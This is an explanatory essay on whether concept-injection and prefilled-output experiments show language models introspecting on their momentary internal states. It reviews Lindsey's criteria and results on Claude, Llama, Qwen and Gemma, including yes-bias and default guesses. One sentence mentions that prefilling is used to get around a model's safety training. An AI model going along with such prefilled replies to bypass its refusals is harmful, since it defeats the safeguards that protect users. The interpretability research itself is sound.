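# Do concept injection and prefilled-output tests reach occurrent states of language models?

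## What would count as an occurrent state in a language model?

Large language models are programs that continue a text one small piece at a time. Companies train them to write as an assistant that answers questions, including questions about itself. If a user asks what it is thinking about, the assistant will usually name something. But models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts, so the answer alone is poor evidence that anything inside the model matches it.

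Two kinds of experiment try to overcome this difficulty by interfering with the model. In concept injection, researchers add a pattern of numbers representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's internal workings while it runs, and ask whether it notices anything. In prefilled-output tests, they write a word into the model's side of the conversation and ask whether it meant to say that word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran both on Claude models, which are made by Lindsey's employer, the AI company Anthropic. Several later papers reuse the injection procedure.

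Both experiments concern what is happening in the model now or was happening a few words ago. Philosophers call such states occurrent.

### Occurrent and dispositional states

"Salt dissolves in water" is true even of salt in a dry cupboard, where nothing is dissolving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) pairs this example with a runner, Corina, who "runs a six-minute mile" even while she is asleep, though she is *running* one only on certain mornings. She cannot be a six-minute miler unless there are conditions under which she would actually run a mile in six minutes.

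The same distinction applies to beliefs. Harry has thought for years that plaid ties are hideous, but the thought only occasionally comes to mind. He has the belief occurrently when it does, and dispositionally the rest of the time. On a common picture of memory, beliefs are kept in storage, and a belief is occurrent while the mind has retrieved it and is using it. An occurrent state is a mental or computational state that is happening at a particular time, such as thinking of bread now. A dispositional state is a standing tendency or capacity that can be present while nothing is happening, such as knowing what bread is.

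Philosophers use this distinction much more often than they define it. Bartlett (2017), in *Occurrent states*, rejects two commonly assumed accounts. One equates occurrent states with conscious states, and the other says that an occurrent state is a disposition showing itself, as when the salt dissolves. Bartlett proposes instead that occurrent states are active states. This account is convenient for studying language models, because the consciousness account would require us to settle whether a model is conscious before we could say whether it has occurrent states. Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, objects to calling an active emotion "occurrent" because the word wrongly suggests a different state from the dormant one. Stout holds that it is the same dispositional state, now in the process of showing itself.

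According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), introspection must yield judgments about one's current mental life, or about the immediate past within some narrow window. You cannot know by introspection alone that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but at most that you now have a vivid memory of doing so. Many philosophers also require that the state exist before the judgment about it. Someone who silently says "I am saying to myself the word *applesauce*" makes the sentence true by saying it, so on this stricter view they have not detected anything.

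### How a transformer runs

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position in a sequence. At each position, the model maintains a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. In Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, this vector has 5,376 entries.

The model passes this vector through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude's internal representations, the vector at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position, and by the last layer the prediction of the next token can be read from it. Multiplying this final vector by a fixed matrix gives a score to every token in the vocabulary.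 The program picks a token according to those scores and appends it to the text, and then the process runs again at the new position, starting from the first layer. The numbers the model computes at one layer and one position during a run are its activations there.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by three sets of fixed weights to produce three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The model then compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions. The better a key matches the query, the more the value from that position counts in a weighted sum, which the layer adds to the residual stream at the current position.

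Information travels only forwards through the text, so the keys and values at position 10 stay the same however the text continues. The software therefore stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them for every new token. Every later position reads from this cache through attention. The software does not need to keep the residual-stream vectors from which the model computed the keys and values. When the model is working on position 50, any information it has from position 10 has come through the tokens of the text or through cached keys and values, either directly or through the positions in between.

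Normally, the cache only saves computation, since the model could recompute it from the text and get the same numbers, give or take rounding. But if a researcher adds a vector at layer 37 of position 10, the keys and values in the layers above change, and the model could no longer recompute them from the prompt's text alone.

### What is momentary and what is standing

The philosophical distinction seems to fit neural networks neatly. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same across conversations and when the model is not running. Chalmers gives the human example of someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep, and a model's weights on an idle server are in roughly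 the same position.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) arrives at the same mapping from how networks work. In its account, an input triggers what the weights store. An association stored in the weights looks like a dispositional belief, and the feature that appears in the activations when the trigger comes looks like an occurrent one. The paper offers this as a suggestion for future work, and the caution is warranted because the two sides are less separate than the contrast "activations versus weights" implies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a feature becomes evident in activations but is encoded by the weights and biases that make parts of the network respond to certain inputs. An activation pattern means "bread" only because of how the rest of the network produces and uses it.

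Chalmers also cautions that finding which concepts are active in a system falls well short of finding what it believes or wants. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, in concept injection, an active bread pattern might belong to a judgment about bread, an intention to say "bread", or neither. Without further evidence, the pattern could amount to at most something like "thinking of bread now".

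The key-value cache is hard to classify as either occurrent or non-occurrent. Unlike the weights, it is specific to one conversation and produced by one particular run. But a cached key stays unused in memory until a later position attends to it, which makes it seem more like something in Harry's warehouse than like a thought at the front of the mind. Whether a cached activation is still a state of the model or only a record of one is an open question, and it becomes pressing when a model answers questions about something it did several tokens ago.

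### Making a concept vector and adding it

To inject a concept, researchers first need a vector for it. Lindsey's standard method starts with a short transcript in which the user writes "Tell me about bread." and the assistant is about to reply. Lindsey records the activation at a chosen layer on the last token before the reply, which is a colon. He then does the same with 100 other words in place of "bread", including desks, gondolas, patience and bacon, and averages those activations to get a baseline. Subtracting the baseline from the bread activation removes what all such prompts share, such as the fact that somebody has asked for information, and should leave what is specific to bread.

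In symbols, with *h* for an activation and *v* for the concept vector:

*v* = *h*(bread) − average *h*(baseline words)

During the test itself, the researchers replace the activation at the chosen layer:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

Here α is the injection strength, the number by which they multiply the concept vector before adding it.

To illustrate the arithmetic of concept injection, suppose a model's residual stream has three numbers instead of several thousand. The activation for "bread" is (3, 1, 0), and three baseline words give (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1). The baseline average is (1, 1, 1), so the concept vector is (3, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1). Later, the model is processing a question unrelated to bread, and its activation is (0.5, 2, 1). Injecting the bread vector at strength 2 adds (4, 0, −2) and gives (4.5, 2, −1). The middle number doesn't change, but the other two now mostly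 reflect the injection. At strength 4 the result is (8.5, 2, −3), and the first and third numbers reflect little of the original activation.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied nearly the same method to 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. The concept vectors had an average length of 4,664, and most experiments added them at layer 37 with a strength of 4, so a typical injected vector had a length of about 18,700. The average similarity between pairs of concept vectors was 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The standard deviation was 0.28, so some concepts overlap considerably.

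Injection strengths cannot be compared directly across papers, because a strength only multiplies whatever length the vector already has. Lindsey got the best results at strengths of 2 and 4, while *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concentrated on strengths from 7 to 10 for a Llama model. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) first rescales its vectors to a standard length, so its α means something different. Papers also compute the vectors differently. For one demonstration, Lindsey made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used many pairs of prompts, one asking the model to talk about the concept and the other to talk about anything, and extracted the main direction in which the pairs differ.

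Lindsey grants that such a vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one. The method records the activation when the model is about to start talking about bread, so the vector may contain something like a readiness to talk about bread as well as the concept itself.

The position of the injection matters as much as its strength. In Lindsey's main test, the injection starts at the line break before the question and continues through the whole answer, so the added pattern is present while the model reports on it. *Detecting the Disturbance* confines some injections to the tokens of a single sentence in the prompt. *Latent Introspection* injects into earlier text and stops before the model begins its answer. Any effect of that injection on the answer must come through the cache, and the report is retrospective, made at a later token position about the model's state at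 an earlier one.

### Putting words in the model's mouth

Prefilling needs no access to the model's internals. A transformer receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with markers showing whose turn is whose, and a user with the right kind of access can write the beginning of the assistant's turn. The model then continues as though it had written the words itself. Lindsey notes that people often use prefilling to get around a model's safety training, by writing the start of a reply it would otherwise refuse to give, and that developers train models to resist this.

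In Lindsey's test, the experimenter asks the model which word comes to mind when it reads a certain sentence, fills in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. The token for "bread" is the same whoever chose it, but the computation leading up to it differs. Just before an answer, the model has computed a prediction of what comes next, and its own words ordinarily come from such predictions. That prediction may have given a prefilled word almost no chance. Lindsey calls the prediction the model's prior "intention", and the test is of interest because the model's later answer might draw on it through the cache. The later answer might equally well come from rereading the sentence and inferring that "bread" was an unlikely thing to say.

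### What a report must do to count as introspective

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria.

1. *Accuracy.* The description is true. Models often fail here, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack.
2. *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to say so is accurate without being grounded. Injection is a natural way to test this, since the experimenter changes the state and watches whether the report changes with it.
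3. *Internality.* The causal influence runs inside the model and does not pass through its own written output. A model that notices after three sentences that it keeps bringing up bread has learned something about itself, but any reader of the three sentences could have learned it too.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model has an internal representation *of* its state, as distinct from the state itself, and the report derives from that representation.

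Lindsey motivates the last criterion, metacognitive representation, with a thought experiment. Someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with the ordinary phrase "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the next word. The resulting sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model did not represent its own state before producing the word. Lindsey's evidence for metacognitive representations is indirect and depends on how the question is worded. If the model has to say whether it notices an injected thought, a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes", so some further step must occur in between. That inference holds only if injections do not make models more likely to say "yes" in general, which Lindsey and others have since tested.

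Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer a different, deliberately lightweight definition of introspection, which requires a self-report to be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They apply it to two cases with Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. They attribute this description to imitation of human writers. In the second, Gemini used the text it had produced to judge whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, was high or low. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

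In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply to the lightweight definition with the example of someone whose temperature is taken while they sleep. If they are shown the reading when they wake, they can correctly say whether they have a fever. The lightweight definition would count this as introspection, though hardly anyone would normally call it that. Song and colleagues require instead that the process be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is a version of what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with the example of knowing that you are hungry without having to observe your own behaviour.

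They also reran the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. A model also judged its own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence. These results are fairly damaging to this example of introspection but less so to the lightweight definition itself, since a defender could say that the reports were simply inaccurate.

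Lindsey prefers the definition of Song and colleagues to the lightweight one, but it is not obvious that a model meeting it would also meet the fourth criterion. The model that blurts out "love" might well satisfy the definition if an outsider would need a computationally demanding probe to learn the same thing. Temperature is also an odd test case for occurrent states, because it is a setting that the user fixes from outside, not something the model is in the middle of doing, and it takes effect only when the program picks a token. Lindsey draws a related distinction by proposing to keep the word "introspection" for access to states and to use "self-modeling" for predicting how one would respond to a hypothetical prompt, which other researchers have also called introspection. In the older vocabulary, self-modeling is knowledge of a disposition.

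### Two questions to keep apart

None of these definitions requires the state to have a particular origin. A model could meet all four of Lindsey's criteria by accurately reporting, through internal access, a pattern that it would never have produced without a researcher's intervention. Each experiment therefore raises two questions, whether the state it tests is a real momentary state of the model and whether the model's report reaches that state.

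Whether an injected state is genuine and whether the model can detect it are separate questions. An injected vector might be an artefact unlike anything in the model's ordinary operation, yet the model might still detect it reliably. Or the state might be genuine and the model's answer only a lucky guess from the text. Bartlett's discussion also shows why it is hard to settle by definition whether an injected state is genuine. The bread pattern normally appears because some text triggers the weights, and injection supplies the pattern without the trigger. The injected pattern therefore seems not to qualify if an occurrent state has to be the manifestation of a disposition, but it may qualify if the state only has to be active, since the later layers compute with it as they would with any other activation.

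The prefill test without injection has the opposite problem. The model's prediction just before the prefilled word was certainly its own, but the model has processed many more tokens by the time anyone asks about it.

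## What do models say when a concept is injected?

Lindsey's main test opens with a message from a user who claims to be an interpretability researcher, someone who studies what goes on inside neural networks. The user says they have found patterns in the model's activity that correspond to concepts, and that they can inject those patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind. The user also says that half the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls. After a prewritten "Ok." from the assistant, the user announces Trial 1 and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

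The injection begins at the line break before "Trial 1", so the model processes the explanation of the experiment normally. The vectors came from 50 randomly chosen words, such as dust, origami and secrecy. For each model, Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread roughly evenly from bottom to top, with 50 trials for each combination. He injected each vector at the layer he had taken it from, so a poor result at some layer could mean either that the layer represents the concept badly or that the rest of the model makes little use of it there.

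### What counts as a success

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply succeeded if it met four conditions:

1. It says that the model notices an injected thought.
2. It names the injected concept, or something closely related.
3. It reports noticing the thought before it mentions the word, or at the same moment.
4. It is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

The third condition is needed because the injection continues while the model writes. The model tends to mention the concept eventually, and it can then read the word in its own output. In one reply to an "amphitheaters" injection, the model first denied any injected thought, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", called this odd and reversed its denial. The reply fails Lindsey's criterion of internality because the reversal came after the word had appeared in the output.

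A reply that opens with "I notice what appears to be an injected thought" is different because the model reports an injection before the text shows any sign of the concept. Whatever caused that report must therefore have come from the model's activations.

The judge's instructions are a little less strict than this reasoning requires. One example of an acceptable answer in them is "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the word, which is close to Lindsey's example of the model that simply outputs "love". Most of the successes he prints are better, since a claim to detect or notice something comes before the word. But he doesn't report how many successes took the weaker form.

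### How often models succeed

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at its best settings, and Opus 4 performed similarly. Injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models (the versions Anthropic offers to customers) claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, far below 20%. Guessing the right word would also be very hard, because the model never saw the list of 50.

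Picking the best layer and strength after seeing the results inflates the 20% figure somewhat, so it is closer to a maximum than a typical rate. But the peak is probably not due to chance, because the same layer also performed best in a separate experiment on distinguishing thoughts from text.

Among the other Claude models, more capable ones did not reliably do better. Some older production models were reluctant to take part, so Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which had the same initial training but were then trained to minimise refusals. Some of these variants often claimed to detect injected thoughts when none had been injected. The Opus 4 variant's false alarms were most often about apples and elephants. The variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still made correct reports significantly more often than false ones.

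Base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, did worse. They had a fairly high rate of false alarms, and no base model's rate of correct identifications exceeded its rate of false alarms. Lindsey concludes that the later training is key to bringing out the ability.

The net score is a harsh measure, however, because a success requires naming the right word, while a false alarm requires only claiming to detect a thought. Suppose a base model claimed to detect a thought in 30% of control trials and 60% of injection trials, but named the right word in only 20% of injection trials. It would score minus 10 points even though injection had doubled its rate of claims. Base models that score zero or below fail the full test, but they might still be sensitive to the injection.

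In a further run with 50 concepts from each of five categories, Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It also had some success with concrete nouns, verbs, countries and famous people.

Successful replies usually do much more than report an injected concept and name it. When Lindsey injected the "constellations" vector, Opus 4.1 said that Orion and the Big Dipper were appearing vividly in its processing. After an "all caps" injection, it correctly connected the thought with loudness or shouting, but also called it overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey regards only the detection and identification as verified. The rest may be embellishment, probably encouraged by a prompt that had already mentioned thoughts and minds. In some hand-picked demonstrations, the model also claimed to have an emotional response to the injection, which the experiment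 cannot check.

### How they fail

At low injection strengths, models most often fail by denying that they notice an injected concept. The pattern may have been too faint to notice, but that can't be the whole explanation, because models also failed to detect some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others.

In a more revealing failure, a model injected with "ocean" denied that there was any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. The injected pattern was plainly active enough to influence the model's words, yet the model answered the question about it incorrectly. Lindsey allows that an introspective process may have occurred but that something else, such as a trained habit of refusing, masked it. Either way, an active concept can shape what a model says without the model reporting it.

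At high strengths, the injected concept dominates the model's response, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "dust" injected, a model described a faint speck of dust as if it were visible. With "vegetables" injected, a model responded that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which suggests that it had lost track of what it was. Stronger injections often produced garbled text. Injection therefore works only within a fairly narrow range of strengths, which varies by concept.

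### Could the injection simply produce a "yes"?

An injected vector might make the model more likely to say yes in general, or less sure when it says no. To test for this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions to which the correct answer is no. Ten were factual, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and ten were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The model did not say yes more often. Its answers became incoherent at very high strengths, but not at strength 2, which he used for the main results.

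This control rules out a strong yes-bias in Opus 4.1, but it is less convincing against a weak one because most of the questions have obvious answers. A push too weak to make a model say that Australia is larger than Asia might still make it say yes to a question about injected thoughts, especially when the user has just put the chance of an injection at 50%. Comparing the model's underlying scores for "yes" and "no" could reveal such a push, which counting answers would miss. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) made that comparison in small open models and found that injection raised the score for "yes" just as much on unrelated questions, though it notes that a model as large as Opus may not have the same problem. Yes-bias alone would not explain why the model then names the right concept, but Lindsey finds the naming unsurprising once the model has said yes, since models with an added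 concept vector tend to talk about that concept anyway. Most of the evidence for introspection therefore has to come from the "yes".

The vector could also produce a "yes" by making the model more likely to talk about the injected concept. If the concept is bread, the easiest way to bring it up in response to the original prompt is to claim that someone injected a thought about it. Lindsey tested this by adding a sentence that asks the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing, which lets it mention bread after answering "no". Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original rate. This is rather good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, although 50 trials are too few to rule out a modest effect of this kind.

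### Asking without explaining the experiment

All these prompts tell the model that someone may be injecting thoughts. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, without mentioning injection, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" It said yes 20% of the time without an injection, and in 42% of 50 trials with one at the best layer and strength 2. Only two of those 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. In one, after "amphitheaters" was injected, it described "architectural spaces layered within my processing". In the other, after "memories" was injected, it talked about different textures of remembering.

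The rise from 20% to 42% may have occurred because the model detected something unusual but couldn't identify it. Or the injection may have pushed the model towards "yes" on a question where it only weakly favoured "no", an effect that the 20 unrelated questions were poorly suited to detect. Lindsey concludes that the original explanation primes the model to detect injections, and that the ability may exist to a lesser degree without that explanation.

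Two other prompts asked the model what it was thinking about and what was going on in its mind, with the concept injected at every token, including those of the question. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 said they were thinking about the injected concept significantly more often than the other models did. Lindsey gives these results less weight because, as in the "love" example, a tendency to say the word is enough to produce a correct answer.

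### Telling a thought from a sentence

Concept vectors come from prompts that contain the concept's word, so an injection might make the model respond as though that word, such as "bread", were written in front of it. Lindsey tested this by injecting a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." The model had to say which word it thought about when it read the sentence in one version of the prompt, and repeat the sentence in the other.

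For the first version, the judge received the model's answer and a list of ten words, including the injected concept, and picked the word most closely related to the answer, so chance was 10%. The model succeeded at repeating the line only if its reply contained the whole sentence exactly, ignoring capitalization. Lindsey measured how often each model succeeded at both tasks across 50 pairs of sentences and concepts. Every model performed well above chance at its best settings, and Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best.

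So the injected concept neither replaced the sentence nor got mixed up with it. Lindsey points out that this is less remarkable than it may sound. Information about the words in the text is available in the early layers, and an injection two thirds of the way through the model leaves those layers unchanged. Attention in the early layers could retrieve the original words when the user asks for a copy, and attention in later layers could retrieve the injected pattern when the user asks about a thought. Lindsey also mentions that both kinds of information may sit in the same layers but in different directions of the residual stream. Either explanation requires the model to connect the word "think" in the question with the right source of information, which it did.

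But a model can name the word without separately recognizing that a thought is present, so this experiment has the same weakness as asking the model what it is thinking about. The Opus models also did substantially worse without the instruction "Answer immediately", and Lindsey takes the result to show only that the ability exists under some conditions.

### An artificial setting and older models

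Models don't encounter concept injection in training or ordinary use, so Lindsey warns that the results may misrepresent what models can do in more natural conditions. The successes are also puzzling, because training cannot have rewarded a model for detecting injections. Any mechanism that detects them must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey used only one prompt or a few for each experiment, and expects the results to depend on the wording, perhaps a good deal. Differences between the Claude models are hard to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. Other researchers have since found detection without false alarms in open models from other developers, including Qwen and Llama in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, so the basic effect is not unique to Claude.

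The Claude models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Lindsey devised the test in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), and finished the experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a variant of the test in which the researchers wrote a claim of detection into Sonnet 4.5's reply and left the model to name the thought. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". The researchers then injected directions found with the J-lens, which identifies the words an activation disposes a model to say now or later. They injected these only into the user's message, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. When they injected "lightning", the model said "lightning" where the reply called for the name of the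 thought, and not earlier. This is evidence against the injection making the model constantly inclined to say the word. But because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, the result does not show whether Sonnet 4.5 would have noticed the injection unprompted.

Outside researchers cannot easily test what Claude says when a concept is injected, because injection requires access to a model's activations and Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran existing versions of the test on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that researchers with access to the leading companies' models now have to show that those models are different.

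## Do models detect the injected concept or only a disturbance?

Suppose researchers inject "bread" and the model replies that it detects a thought about bread. The model may have noticed the bread pattern and reported it, which is the natural interpretation, but less impressive processes could produce the same reply. At least four explanations could account for the model's claim to detect a thought, and they lead to different predictions.

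- *Reading the concept.* The model registers that a bread pattern is active. It should then say yes more readily when asked about bread than when asked about oceans, and its wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "toast".
- *Sensing an anomaly.* The injection makes the model's activations unusual, and the model registers that something is off but not what it is. It should say yes just as readily when asked about oceans, and its wrong guesses should have no connection with bread.
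- *Yes-bias.* The injection pushes every answer towards "yes", including the answer to whether the Earth is flat.
- *Raised uncertainty.* The injection makes the model less sure of whatever it would otherwise have answered. A firm "no" moves towards "yes", and a firm "yes" moves towards "no".

The model identifies the concept as bread from its own activations only under the first explanation. Under the other three, it can still name bread because the injection continues while it writes and makes the word more likely. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online study of 14 open models, calls this effect "concept leakage".

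### Yes-bias and raised uncertainty in open models

The clearest evidence that the "yes" can be empty comes from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, researchers told the model that they might inject a thought at a certain sentence, injected a vector at that sentence's tokens and asked whether it had detected anything. They compared the model's scores (logits) for "YES" and "NO" instead of counting its answers. Without an injection, the score for "NO" was 3.96 higher, which makes "NO" about 50 times as likely as "YES". The strongest injection at the earliest layer reduced this gap by 3.19. Judged by the direction of that change, the model detected 97% of these injections, although on average it would still have answered "NO".

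But the same injections moved the balance by 3.22 when the question was something like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the movements on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999, and subtracting one from the other left almost nothing. The effect depended on the injection's layer and strength, but not on what the question asked. From layer 8 upwards, the average injection moved the balance slightly towards "NO" on both kinds of question, so "yes-bias" is not quite the right name for the effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, by three of the same researchers, reports the same correlation for the same model and settings, so it is safest to count the two reports as one result.

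*Introspection or entropy?* made a similar comparison in models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. It subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the question about injected thoughts, so a model that introspects should score well above zero. The average was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16, but scores differed greatly between models. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored +4.1, while one with 32 billion scored −2.8. With differences this large, the average is a poor guide to any individual model. It would also be surprising if the much smaller model were better at introspection.

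The model's initial confidence explained much of the shift. The more strongly a model favoured "no" without an injection, the further the injection moved it towards "yes". This could still be a yes-bias, so the study also included reversed questions, such as whether the Earth is round and whether this was a control trial. A yes-bias should make the model surer that the Earth is round, whereas raised uncertainty should make it less sure. In several models, including Gemma-27B and Qwen-235B, the injection moved factual answers away from a correct "yes". Other models' results were harder to explain. Qwen-14B became more inclined to call an injection trial a control trial, while Mistral-123B showed roughly what introspection predicts, moving towards "no" on the question about the trial but not on the factual ones. Across all the questions, though, strong preferences for either answer weakened,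 which favours raised uncertainty over a simple yes-bias.

Opus 4.1 passed Lindsey's control questions, which is some evidence that injection doesn't simply push it toward "yes". The strength of that evidence depends on how firmly the model favored "no" before the injection. If "no" leads by 8 logits, a shift of 3 raises the chance of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.7%, which would be hard to notice. If "no" leads by only 1, the same shift raises it from 27% to 88%. The control results still carry some weight, because Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms and so must have started from a fairly firm "no" on the question about injected thoughts as well. If its true false-alarm rate was 3%, an injection would have to shift the balance by about 2 logits to raise the chance of "yes" to 20%. A shift of that size could still go unnoticed on questions as easy as most of Lindsey's.

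The same study also tested whether models detect the concept itself. Models were told that they might have received a thought about oceans, and were injected with either the "oceans" vector or one for a very different concept, such as "masquerades". No model was significantly more inclined to say yes when the injected concept matched the one in the question. The study concludes that these models fail Lindsey's criteria of internality and metacognitive representation. That conclusion is too strong, because a model could represent that its processing is disturbed without representing which concept is disturbing it. The result is evidence against models detecting the concept itself, but it fits all three other explanations.

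### Telling a strong injection from a weak one

Llama 3.1 8B did much better on tasks where a general push towards "yes" could not help it. In another experiment in *Detecting the Disturbance*, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. With injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6, where chance was 50%. It also identified which of ten sentences contained an injection with up to 88% accuracy, where chance was 10%.

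*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* extended both tasks to six Llama and Gemma models. Every model except the smallest, Llama-1B, scored well above chance at its best layer and strength. Averaged over the layers and strengths tested, however, the 8B model found the right sentence among ten only 17% of the time. Training on examples of this task raised Llama-1B's average from 10% to 61%. Its average on the strength comparison, which it had not trained on, rose from 30% to 52%. The paper calls this generalization, but 52% is about what guessing would give.

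These results show that information about a momentary disturbance can affect the answer, and that this information comes in degrees. They don't show that the model identifies the concept, since the concept is the same in both sentences. They also aren't a smaller version of what Lindsey found in Claude, because the 8B model succeeded only with injections in the first few layers and fell to chance in later layers, whereas Claude did best about two thirds of the way through. At the earliest layers, the residual stream encodes little more than the word at each position, so adding a vector there is rather like changing the words. Finding the affected sentence may then be much like noticing which of ten sentences reads strangely.

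### Detection without identification

The largest study of the question, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used much bigger models. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald ran Lindsey's test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other nouns as the concepts, and ran more than 87,000 injection trials.

Neither model claimed to detect a thought in any control trial, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With an injection, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30, and Llama's from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. The detection rates leave out garbled and off-topic replies, which Lindsey counted as failures, so they are not directly comparable with Opus 4.1's 20%.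 Qwen detected injections most often at layer 30 but named them most often at layer 70, which suggests that the two abilities are separate.

Lederman and Mahowald, like Lindsey, found little sign of a general bias toward answering yes. But when they kept the story about researchers injecting thoughts and changed only the question, the injections produced some absurd answers. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. In 16% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

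Lederman and Mahowald call this a yes-bias specific to the prompt. The injection seems to make the model more likely to agree with a strange story, which Lindsey's twenty unrelated questions could not have revealed. At the layers they used in their later experiments, the model still claimed to have an injected thought more often than it made any of these false claims. So some sensitivity to the injection remains after this correction, but it is weaker than the raw detection rates suggest.

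They also found signs of detection in trials where the model said no. Using the logit lens, which reads next-word scores from an intermediate layer as though it were the last, they found that the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The late layers then lowered the odds again. On simple questions with the answer "no", injection substantially lowered the odds of "yes", whereas yes-bias and raised uncertainty would both increase them. This is hard to reconcile with *Introspection or entropy?*, which included a Qwen model of the same size. That paper used the final scores rather than following the odds through the layers, which may explain some of the conflict.

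#### Why so many apples?

Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of the 4,733 trials in which it named a wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high in both models. If the models were detecting the injected concept, even imperfectly, their mistakes should tend to resemble that concept rather than repeat the same words.

The models may guess "apple" partly because it is a typical example of a word. When Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. But it gave only 2.4% when they asked for a random word, and "apple" was not likely at any layer when they used the injection prompt without injecting anything. Llama rarely favoured "apple" on such prompts, so we don't know why it guessed "apple" after injections. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts,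 and Llama's showed the same tendency. Apples also appeared in the false alarms of one Claude variant.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models fall back on a default answer when they detect something unusual but cannot identify it. The mistakes alone cannot establish this for every trial, because they come only from trials in which identification failed. The models might have detected the concept itself in the trials they got right. Three further experiments bear on that possibility.

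#### Pulling detection and identification apart

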